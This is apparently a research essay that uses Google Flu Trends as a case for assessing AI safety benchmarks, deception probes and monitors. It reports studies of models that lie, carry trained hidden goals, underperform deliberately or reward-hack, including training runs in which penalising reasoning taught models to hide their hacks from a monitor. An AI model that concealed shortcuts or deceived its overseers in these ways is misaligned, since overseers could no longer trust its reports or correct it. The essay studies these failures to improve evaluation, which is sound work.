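| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

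Four categories pass, but with only 13 models, their margins of 0.003 to 0.029 mean very little. The failures at the bottom are much clearer. A model's good privacy score on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will score well on privacy on another, and better evidence that it will score well on hate speech on the first.

The discriminant correlations are high in every row, which could mean that each benchmark mostly measures a general willingness to answer. That isn't necessarily a defect, since a developer that trains a model to refuse requests for malware probably also trains it to refuse requests for help with fraud. The abliterated models also push up the correlations, because a model that refuses nothing will score near the bottom in every category. A version of the table without these models would be useful.

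Measures can agree without measuring the right thing. Google's estimates agreed closely with doctor visits, but both agreed less well with actual flu infections. Safety benchmarks can likewise agree because they share a bias, or because they all partly measure capability.

Yu and colleagues' main study reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and suggests that many designers never specified the target precisely enough to test. Only 79 (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Most (81%) test only for known risks with predetermined prompts, and 68% use single exchanges, although many harms develop over a long conversation. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main result is the share of answers that pass or fail, so a rude reply and instructions for a weapon can count equally. Just 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those include a principled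 reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

They also show why a pass rate alone doesn't measure risk. They estimate exposure by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, had similar refusal rates for requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%). But it answered more than twice the share of hateful requests, and those were nearly three times as common, so the estimated exposure was about six times as high (7 per 100,000 conversations against 1). The calculation assumes that real requests are as difficult to refuse as the benchmark's, which nobody has checked.

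The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the difference between test results and real behaviour an "evaluation gap". It gives three reasons for the gap: many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers can't anticipate every failure.

One of its examples is a study of models that researchers trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Bengio and colleagues infer from this that some harms surface only in deployment. The study is better evidence that the benchmarks were too narrow, since the researchers found the errors by testing. Their other example fits the claim better. Medical models with strong benchmark results still gave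 some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

### Ranking models and raising alarms

A score can be useful without being accurate. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer, and a smoke detector can warn of a fire without measuring its size. On this view, a safety benchmark doesn't need to report the correct level of safety, because developers mainly need to know which model is safer and when something is wrong.

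A score with errors can still rank things correctly if the error is about the same for everything being compared. Google's estimates met that condition within a season, so they were good at showing which weeks were worse, but they didn't meet it between seasons. In the CDC's figures, excess illness was 59.2 percentage points in autumn 2009, about twice the 27.3 in 2012–13. In Google's estimates, it was 43.8 in autumn 2009 and 73.2 in 2012–13, so anyone using them to rank the two epidemics would have got the order wrong.

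Large differences between models hold up better than small ones when the benchmark changes. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, the safest model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, always ranked in the top three. A model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions depending on the questions and the scoring. Buyers and regulators usually have to choose between fairly similar models, whose rankings are least stable.

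Even successive models from one developer can be hard to compare. Williams and colleagues checked whether OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, could predict whether a type of harmful content would become more or less common in real use. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests got the direction right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulated deployments got it right 92% of the time on the same categories. So a score with large errors can rank models well if the test resembles real use.

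An alarm has to go off when the danger is real and stay quiet otherwise. Google Flu Trends did reasonably well in the six ordinary seasons before the 2009 pandemic, when the original model put the start of the national epidemic within three weeks of CDC's date. But it gave no national alarm in the spring of 2009. The revised model then signalled an epidemic eight weeks too early in both 2011–12 and 2012–13.

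Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much the silence of an AI safety test is worth. Suppose that a dangerous model would fail each trial with probability $q_1$ and an acceptable one with probability $q_0$. If a model passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the odds that it is dangerous are multiplied by

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

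A clean test result is good evidence against common failures but nearly worthless against very rare ones. If a dangerous model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure cut the odds that the tested model is the dangerous one by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Cutting them tenfold takes 458 prompts in the first case and about 4,600 in the second. It takes about 460,000 if the dangerous model fails once in 100,000 prompts and the acceptable one half as often.

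Besides adding prompts, using attacks that better separate dangerous models from acceptable ones can also help. If an attack works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attack cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If it works on 90% and 85%, a failed attack cuts those odds only by a factor of 1.5. A high success rate alone doesn't make a test informative. The ForbiddenQuestions scoring method, for example, marks nearly every model unsafe.

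A test that raises an alarm can be informative without being representative. If testers can reliably reproduce a dangerous output, the model is capable of producing it, however odd the prompt, though this doesn't show how often it would do so in real use. The value of a clean result is harder to judge, because $q_1$ and $q_0$ have to come from models already known to be dangerous or acceptable.

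## Checks that test whether a signal tracks its target

Models already known to be dangerous are scarce, so a developer can rarely measure directly how well a safety signal tracks its target. The developer can still look for specific ways the signal might fail. The eight checks below run roughly from least to most demanding. The early ones need little beyond data the developer already has, while the last needs a steady supply of true values for the target. Several of these checks would have raised doubts about Google Flu Trends before the 2009 pandemic.

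### The mechanism and the number of candidates

Before looking at the results, a developer should write down why they expect the signal to track the target and how many candidate signals they are considering.

Google's proposed mechanism was that people who fall ill search for symptoms and remedies. If that is right, searches should rise with illness in any month, and "symptoms of flu" should be a better guide than "symptoms of bronchitis", because bronchitis has many other causes. Nearly half of the original model's search volume came from queries about complications of flu and their symptoms. Comparing the chosen queries with the mechanism would have given reason to ask how well the model would work outside cough season. Counting the candidate queries would also have helped, because with 50 million candidates and only four winters of data, chance alone could produce a close fit to the training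 weeks.

For an AI signal, the count should include every network layer, prompt wording, scoring rule and threshold that the developer tried.

A proposed mechanism can also be right but incomplete. Sick people did search for flu, but healthy people who had read about it in the news probably did too.

### Trivial baselines

A signal should predict its target better than a simple baseline does. For flu, the obvious baseline was CDC's own data from earlier weeks. On weeks not used to fit the models, Google Flu Trends had a mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between predicted and actual values) of 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a model that used only old CDC figures and the time of year. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232.

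Google Flu Trends failed as a replacement for the official data, but adding it to that data cut the error by a quarter. A signal that is less accurate than a baseline can still contain information that the baseline lacks.

An even simpler baseline is to repeat last week's CDC figure. Yang, Santillana and Kou report in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* that this correlated with the current figure at 0.961 between 2009 and 2015, while Google's estimates correlated at 0.875. The 0.906 that Google's original model achieved before the pandemic is also below the baseline's correlation, although the periods differ. Google did better at predicting week-to-week changes, which correlated with changes in the CDC's figures at 0.706, against 0.436 for the baseline. This explains why combining the two sources helped.

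AI benchmarks need the same comparison. On R-Judge, for example, always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied a set of lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knew. Nearly all of the lies (125 of 139 for one model) were phrased as denials of knowledge, and few of the honest answers were. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge therefore ranked the lies with an AUROC of 0.916. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A lie detector that scored 0.91 on this set might have learned only to look for "I do not know".

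Beating a baseline shows only that the signal contains something extra. The extra information may have nothing to do with the target.

### Held-out kinds of case

Google tested Flu Trends on 42 held-out weeks from another ordinary winter. To learn whether the model would work in a different kind of season, Google needed to leave one kind of outbreak out of the training data entirely and test the model on it.

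Google had no data on a flu outbreak outside winter, so the result of this check in 2008 would have been "untested". It could have run a weaker version by choosing its queries from the other winters alone and testing them on the early, severe season of 2003–04.

For an AI signal, the held-out kind could be a type of lie, a family of models or a style of prompt. Holding out topics is not enough. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the prompts on all three subjects shared a template, and the probe may have learned to recognise that. *Rift* acknowledges that a stricter test would train on one format of deception and test on another.

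This check covers only the kinds of cases somebody has collected, so a developer can't hold out a form of deception that nobody has seen yet.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a case that shares the suspected cause but not the target. If the signal still responds, it is at least partly tracking that cause.

Google's own results included a negative control, the query "oscar nominations", which ranked 81st out of 50 million queries for how well it matched flu. Nobody searches for the Oscars because of flu, so its high rank showed how well a query could match flu just by following the calendar. Google did not include it in the 45 queries it kept, but could still have tested how much of the match for those 45 came from the calendar. A different winter illness, such as RSV, could have served as another control. If Google's estimates rose when RSV was spreading and flu was not, they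 were measuring winter illness in general.

For a lie detector, the best control is an honest answer in the same words as a lie. Al Zami and colleagues also controlled for the method itself by scoring the same answers with 1,000 random directions in the model's activations, which shows how well a detector can do without learning anything. Passing a negative control rules out only the cause it was built to test, and the developer has to think of that cause first.

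### Adjustment for the shared cause

If the developer can measure the shared cause, the next step is to remove its effect and measure the correlation that remains, as the July 2026 audit did for capability. For flu, this would have meant subtracting the usual level for the time of year from both the estimates and CDC's figures, then correlating the remainders. With only four winters of data, the usual level would have been uncertain.

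Al Zami and colleagues adjusted a detector for wording. They built it from 60 questions that a model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial into the model's reply to every question and took the average difference in activations between the two groups. This "knowledge direction" ranked the lies about hazardous questions with an AUROC of 0.865. When they removed the component that follows the wording of a denial, the AUROC fell to 0.349, worse than guessing. On replies with identical wording, however, removing it barely changed the AUROC, from 0.793 to 0.792. Wording therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the headline result.

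Adjustment can't remove a cause that the developer hasn't measured.

### Interventions

A correlation that comes from a shared cause should break when someone changes one of the variables directly. A developer can change the property while holding the surface features fixed, or do the reverse. A good signal should change in the first case but not in the second.

Researchers could not infect a city to see how searches changed, but they could simulate a rise in flu-related messages without a rise in illness. Culotta (2010), in *Detecting influenza outbreaks by analyzing Twitter messages*, did so with messages from September 2009 to May 2010. The share of messages that contained "flu", "cough", "headache" or "sore throat" correlated with the CDC's figures at 0.95 on held-out weeks. But so many candidate terms correlated with those figures that correlation was little help in choosing between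 them. Even "flu shot" exceeded 0.90, though a vaccine recall would make that phrase much more common without any increase in illness.

Culotta therefore trained a classifier on 206 hand-labelled messages to keep only those that reported an illness. The filter barely changed the correlation on the real data. Culotta then added up to 100,000 copies of irrelevant messages, mostly from news services, to the last five weeks without changing CDC's figures. In this simulation, the mean squared error was 0.077 without the filter and 0.023 with the stricter of its two versions, a difference that the correlation on the real data had not shown. With 100,000 extra messages, however, every version produced a false epidemic.

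To test a signal meant to detect lying, AI researchers can train a copy of a model to have a hidden goal and compare its false denials with another model's true ones. They can also reword honest answers to look like lies and check whether the signal changes. A third test, called steering, adds a probe's direction to the model's activations to see whether the model behaves differently. However, a property that researchers train into a model may not resemble one that arises by itself.

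### Patterns in the errors

Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out, systematic errors are a sign that a signal is tracking something other than its target. Google's errors were systematic. One week's error predicted the next week's, and the size and direction of the errors varied with the time of year. A plot of the errors would have shown that the estimates had been running high since August 2011, well before the failure became news in 2013.

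*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) shows how errors can reveal what a signal measures. Its detector classifies a model's answers to unrelated questions that follow a suspected lie. The paper reports that the detector's output had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.96 with the probability that the model would lie in its next answers. The detector raised false alarms about models that had not yet lied but were likely to, and it could miss a model that had lied once and would not lie again. It was therefore measuring something closer to readiness to lie than to lying.

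Finding such patterns in AI agents means reading their logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where a pass or fail score did not show why an agent passed or failed. Some agents passed coding tasks by copying the fix from the project's history. Others failed because a tool was missing or the scoring was too strict. In a test of airline customer service, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the measured reliability of leading agents by nearly 50%. A pass or fail score also gives the same failing result to an agent that makes a typing error and one that deletes a branch of the code.

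To study a signal's errors, we need to know which of its results are wrong. CDC data showed this for Google Flu Trends within two weeks, but an AI model's lie will not appear in any list of mistakes if nobody has identified it.

### Continued measurement and recalibration

The last check never ends. The developer keeps collecting true values and uses them to correct the signal. ARGO, the flu model that Yang and colleagues built, does this every week. It estimates the current level of influenza-like illness from CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks and the current volume of 100 search terms:

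$$y_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{52} a_k\, y_{t-k} + \sum_{m=1}^{100} b_m\, S_{m,t} + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logit of CDC's figure for week $t$, $S_{m,t}$ is the logarithm of the volume of search term $m$, and $e_t$ is the error. Each week, ARGO re-estimates the constant $c$ and the weights $a_k$ and $b_m$ from the most recent two years of data. With 152 weights and only 104 weeks of data, an ordinary fit would be impossible. ARGO instead minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, $\lambda\left(\sum_k|a_k| + \sum_m|b_m|\right)$, which sets most of the weights to zero. It kept an average of 14 search terms per week.

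The table gives each method's mean absolute error divided by the error from repeating last week's CDC figure. A value below 1 means the method was more accurate than that baseline.

| Period | Google Flu Trends | Three past weeks of CDC data | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 2010–11 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 2011–12 | 3.28 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2012–13 | 5.03 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
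| 2013–14 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 2014–15 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| March 2009 to July 2015 | 1.83 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

In 2012–13, ARGO's average error was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for Google Flu Trends. Over the whole period, Google's mean squared error was about 13 times ARGO's (95% interval 5 to 92). Google's figure for the pandemic makes its model look too accurate, because Google had fitted the revised model to part of that period.

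ARGO's penalty also often gave zero weight to spurious search terms such as "march vacation". When the pandemic began, ARGO's estimate was too low in the week ending 2 May 2009, because data from past seasons lowered it towards the level of a normal spring. A week later, ARGO had moved some of the weight from past flu levels to current searches, and its estimate recovered.

Yang and colleagues designed ARGO in 2015, when they already knew how Google's model had failed, so a live test would have been harder. Still, ARGO used only data that would have been available at each date, and it beat the other models by a wide margin every winter. It depends completely on CDC data. A change to Google's search page would distort its estimates until enough new CDC figures had arrived to correct the weights.

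### How a deception probe is built

Deception probes are a good signal to put through these checks because researchers have tested them heavily. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, every token has a list of activations $h$, usually several thousand numbers. A linear probe gives each number a weight and converts the total into a probability:

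$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate the labelled honest and deceptive responses at one layer. To use the probe, they average the score over a response and flag the response if the average exceeds a threshold.

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt it and described the method in *Did you lie?*. The training data are factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The method cuts the last five words from each statement and trains the probe on the activations of the last five remaining tokens. It sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

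Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected it, the detection rate on a set of role-playing lies fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe was unchanged, so the result depended heavily on the threshold. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found strong performance in several settings but stressed that current probes were not yet robust.

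### Whether the labelled lies are lies

Most of the checks need examples of deception with reliable labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't have them. Chughtai had also worked on the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, so the critique comes partly from inside the field.

Researchers want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, but much of what they label as deception may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably learned a response to the name rather than a plan to mislead her. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

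Role-play is another problem. In one widely used test, the model is told that it is a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A deception probe that doesn't flag these answers may be correct, because playing a role isn't the same as deceiving someone.

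A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept that identity even after they told it to stop role-playing, though the same request almost always made it drop the fictional roles. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, it was mistaken rather than lying when it said so.

They consider five ways around these problems and find each useful but insufficient:

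- Detecting statements that the model believes to be false, with no need to show intent, still requires knowing what it believes.
- Labels taken from the model's written reasoning count every lie that it doesn't write about as honest, so they can't show whether a probe detects unwritten deception.
- Training a belief into a model leaves researchers having to check that the belief took hold.
- Deception found in real use has more possible explanations than deception in a controlled test.
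- Probes trained on simple lies may work on strategic ones, but nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic lies.

How much the critique matters depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that it could be one useful tool among several. The critique is very damaging to the strong hope but less so to the weak one, because a monitor that catches an agent stealing data is useful whether or not the agent was being strategic.

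### Deception probes put through the checks

Probes rely on the plausible but unproven assumption that a model's activations differ in some consistent way whenever it outputs a statement it believes to be false. Smith and colleagues point out that a pattern of behaviour need not have a single internal cause. A chess program can keep finding the same kind of attack by searching through moves, without any component that represents that attack.

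Different kinds of lie seem to overlap only partly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 types of deception, and the matching probe was among the three best detectors for only half of the types. Some types were easy for many of the probes to detect, which suggests that the types also share a signal.

A signal chosen from many candidates can look better than it is. For lies about hazardous questions, Al Zami and colleagues trained probes the same way at two layers of the same model. At layer 20 the AUROC was 0.109, so the probe usually ranked honest answers above lies. At layer 40 it was 0.936. A developer who tried every layer and reported only the best would give a very misleading impression, so probes pass this check only if the developer fixes the layer in advance or chooses it on separate data.

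Results against baselines are mixed. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues report the strongest results so far in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 settings, and some of their probes combine information from six layers and many tokens. They then tested the probes on AI agents told to carry out a hidden task alongside their official one. After each action, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was much wider at thresholds that allowed 1% false positives. On one large model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than an outside language model did.

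A simpler baseline is to ask the model whether it was truthful and compare the probabilities it gives to an admission and a denial. On eight models with hidden goals, this did about as well as the probes, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probes. But on the agents with hidden tasks, the best probe caught more than the same kind of question did.

Most probes fail when researchers test them on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests, probes averaged 0.983 on the type of data they were trained on and 0.732 on five others, and 6 of the 30 combinations did worse than guessing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found the same pattern, including one probe that was nearly perfect on the kind of lie it was trained on but scored about 0.28 on other kinds.

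Cooney and colleagues tested a harder change, from lies that a prompt requests to lies trained into the model. They trained 13 models to have a secret, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They kept only lies where the written reasoning showed that the model knew the truth, and they checked some of the secrets indirectly. For example, a model that believed the user was a woman often used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A new probe, trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

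The probes by Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on seven of the same kinds of hidden goal and one new kind. Their AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately underperforms at maths, compared with a median of 0.75 for the new probe by Cooney and colleagues. More varied training data probably explains much of the improvement, since performance on the agents with hidden tasks was still rising when Hollinsworth and colleagues ran out of data. Poor transfer may therefore be due more to small training sets than to a general weakness of probes.

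These hidden-goal tests are also interventions, and probes do fairly well on them. In one comparison, two models denied in the same way that they had a particular goal, but one of them did have it. A probe told the two models apart with an AUROC of 0.995, which no monitor that reads only the text could do.

Probes also narrowly pass the negative control in which all replies have identical wording. Al Zami and colleagues took 190 replies that all read "I do not know the answer," 78 of which were lies. An ordinary probe separated the lies from the other replies with an AUROC of 0.779, while the best 2.5% of random directions reached 0.733 or more. With that many replies, sampling noise alone would rarely take a random direction above about 0.58, so the lies and the other replies must differ in some other way. The most likely difference is the topic of the questions, which identical wording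 doesn't control for, and some of the probe's 0.779 may come from that as well.

Steering gives less support. When Al Zami and colleagues added the ordinary probe's direction to a model's activations, the rate at which the model disclosed an unfavourable fact changed by −0.09, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.04. A direction built from deceptive role-play lowered the disclosure rate by 0.28, possibly by making the model talk like those characters. The probe may therefore be detecting a by-product of deception instead of part of its cause. It could still work, but a by-product could disappear in a later model more easily than a cause could.

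The errors are hard to interpret because some labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to recheck another common set of lies about hazardous questions, in which a model picks a wrong answer under pressure. The checking model disagreed with the answer marked as correct for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. A perfect probe would therefore appear to make many mistakes on that set.

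Hollinsworth and colleagues also attribute their worst result to a faulty label. They argue that the maths model did not really believe it had a hidden goal when they asked, and they point out that the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They explain another miss similarly. They had trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers only. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, and they suggest that the model in its free-user role did not believe it had the goal.

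Both explanations may be right. But if researchers can attribute every miss to a missing belief, no result could show that the probe had failed. They need to choose a measure of belief before they see the probe's scores.

Probes are furthest from passing the recalibration check. On the models with trained secrets, the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. It could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Similarly, the layer-40 probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on lies about hazardous questions but caught none of the 139 lies at the standard threshold. AUROC does not depend on the overall level of the scores, just as correlation did not depend on the overall level of Google's estimates. Adjusting the threshold for each dataset helps somewhat, but with a 1% false-positive rate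 on each dataset's own honest answers, the ordinary probe still caught only 32% of lies on average.

A low false-positive rate also matters more in real use than in a balanced test. Suppose a probe catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers, which is about the best result on the hidden goals. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, only about one flag in 22 will be correct. To set the threshold well, a developer would need a regular supply of confirmed lies from the model in use. But for now, almost all labelled lies come from models that researchers prompted or trained to lie.

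## Selecting and training on a safety signal

A developer with a safety signal that passes these checks will want to use it to choose between models and to train them. Google never used its flu estimate this way. Lowering the estimate would not have reduced the number of people with flu, and nobody stood to gain from making it look better.

The public reacted to Google Flu Trends, but only a little. When the service launched in 2008, the *New York Times* printed a query from the model, and Copeland and colleagues recall that searches for it rose immediately. They expected that publishing the whole list would distort the estimates enough to make the service useless, so Google kept the list secret. The extra searches probably came from curious readers. The 2014 critique in *Science* also considered deliberate manipulation but found no sign of it in Google Flu Trends. Such manipulation does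 happen on Twitter, where political campaigns try to make their candidates trend because journalists are watching.

AI developers want good safety scores and can produce them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* describes whole development pipelines organised around benchmarks and safety audits, with developers competing on the results. Training already relies on similar signals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a review of the arguments on both sides, points out that the leading methods reward a model when its answer looks good to a person or another model. Safety scores are therefore open to adaptation, meaning that the relation between proxy and target can change because someone measures or rewards the proxy.

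### Goodhart's law and the flu record

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People now usually put Goodhart's law more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the relation between a goal and its proxy that optimisation causes. They describe four variants:

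- Regressional: choosing the highest score also chooses a large error in the score, so the winner is usually worse than it looks.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relation no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: whoever relies on the proxy intervenes in a way that changes its relation to the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises them without teaching anybody anything.
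- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy. The standard (possibly untrue) story is that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

By this definition, most of the flu failures were not Goodhart effects, because nobody was optimising the estimate. The exception is Google's choice of queries, which it optimised to match past flu data closely. That made a regressional effect likely, so the model should have done somewhat worse on new data. But its correlation was higher on the held-out winter than on the training data, so the effect must have been small.

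Two other failures resemble Goodhart effects without the optimisation. In spring 2009, a relation between searches and flu that Google had learned from ordinary winters broke down in unfamiliar conditions, as in the extremal variant, but a virus rather than optimisation had created those conditions. If Google's improvements to its search engine inflated the later estimates, that failure resembles the causal variant, because the improvements changed the searches without changing the amount of flu. Nothing in the flu record resembles the adversarial variant.

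Google Flu Trends shows how a proxy can fail when nobody is optimizing for it. A safety score can fail in all the same ways, and also because developers select models by it or train on it.

### Choosing the model with the best score

Choosing between finished models is the milder use of a safety signal, because it leaves each model as it was. Suppose that the score and the models' true safety both follow normal distributions, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that they correlate at $r$. The expected true safety $T$ of a model with score $P$ is then

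$$E(T \mid P) = r\,P$$

If a safety score has a correlation of 0.6 with true safety, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its expected true safety is only 0.6 × 2.5, or about 1.5, standard deviations above the mean. The rest of its lead comes from chance error in the score.

The selection was still worth doing. A model picked at random would have an expected safety of 0, and the chance that the winner is less safe than the average candidate is only about 4%. But reporting the winning score as a fair measurement of the winner would be a mistake. On a second, equally good test with unrelated errors, the same model would score about 0.9 on average, even though nobody had cheated and the model had not changed.

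This calculation assumes that very large errors are as rare as a normal distribution implies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how selecting harder stops helping, and eventually makes the result worse, when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the target. This happens because the top scores increasingly belong to the candidates with the largest errors.

A small change to the example produces this effect. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 can beat the test, perhaps because its training data included the answers. Such a candidate always gets the top score but is only as safe as the average candidate.

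| Candidates | Best score, ordinary errors | Winner's expected safety, ordinary errors | Winner's expected safety if 1 in 1,000 beats the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 0.00 |

Choosing the top scorer from a larger pool of candidates always helps if the test makes only ordinary errors. But if a few candidates can score well without being safe, a developer does better choosing from 100 candidates than from 1,000, and choosing from 10,000 is no better than picking at random. The overall correlation would hardly reveal this problem in advance, because a sample of 100 models would probably contain no such candidate.

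### Training on the signal

Training on a safety signal changes the models, so it can also change how the signal correlates with safety. If a model can raise its score either by behaving better or by only appearing to, training will tend to strengthen whichever it finds first.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how reward hacking usually develops. Early in training, answers that score higher are better. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features. A correlation that researchers measured before training may therefore not hold for the trained model.

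As with GPT-6 Astra, flags can drop because misconduct fell or because the monitor catches less of it. Training a model to avoid flags can produce either result.

In October 2026, Google published a case with separate evidence on selecting for a safety signal and on training against one. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to safety for its new model, and the figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

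Cheng (2026) quotes the key results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. That 10% drop is much smaller than the 61% drop in hacking-related words, so the model probably also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned. Anyone tracking those words would have seen a large improvement while hacking got worse.

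In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less, but not that it caused the extra hacking, because reinforcement learning often strengthens shortcuts that earn reward. A single small run also can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

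OpenAI had found a similar effect in a deliberate experiment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* paper, in which researchers trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor read its reasoning for signs of hacking. The model learned to hack without making it obvious in its reasoning. Since two companies have reported the same effect, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

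### Acting on a causal signal

Training on a signal can be unsafe even when the signal has a causal link to the target, as a heart-drug trial from the late 1980s showed. People who have many premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. Drugs could suppress those beats, so doctors reasonably hoped that they would also save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

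According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the researchers first gave patients the drugs openly and kept only those who responded. They then randomly assigned about 1,500 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. In April 1989, the researchers stopped both drugs because more patients were dying on them than on the placebo.

In the final results, after an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs also increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. Of the patients on the drugs, 5.7% died of an irregular heartbeat or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.2% on the placebo (Wiki Journal Club).

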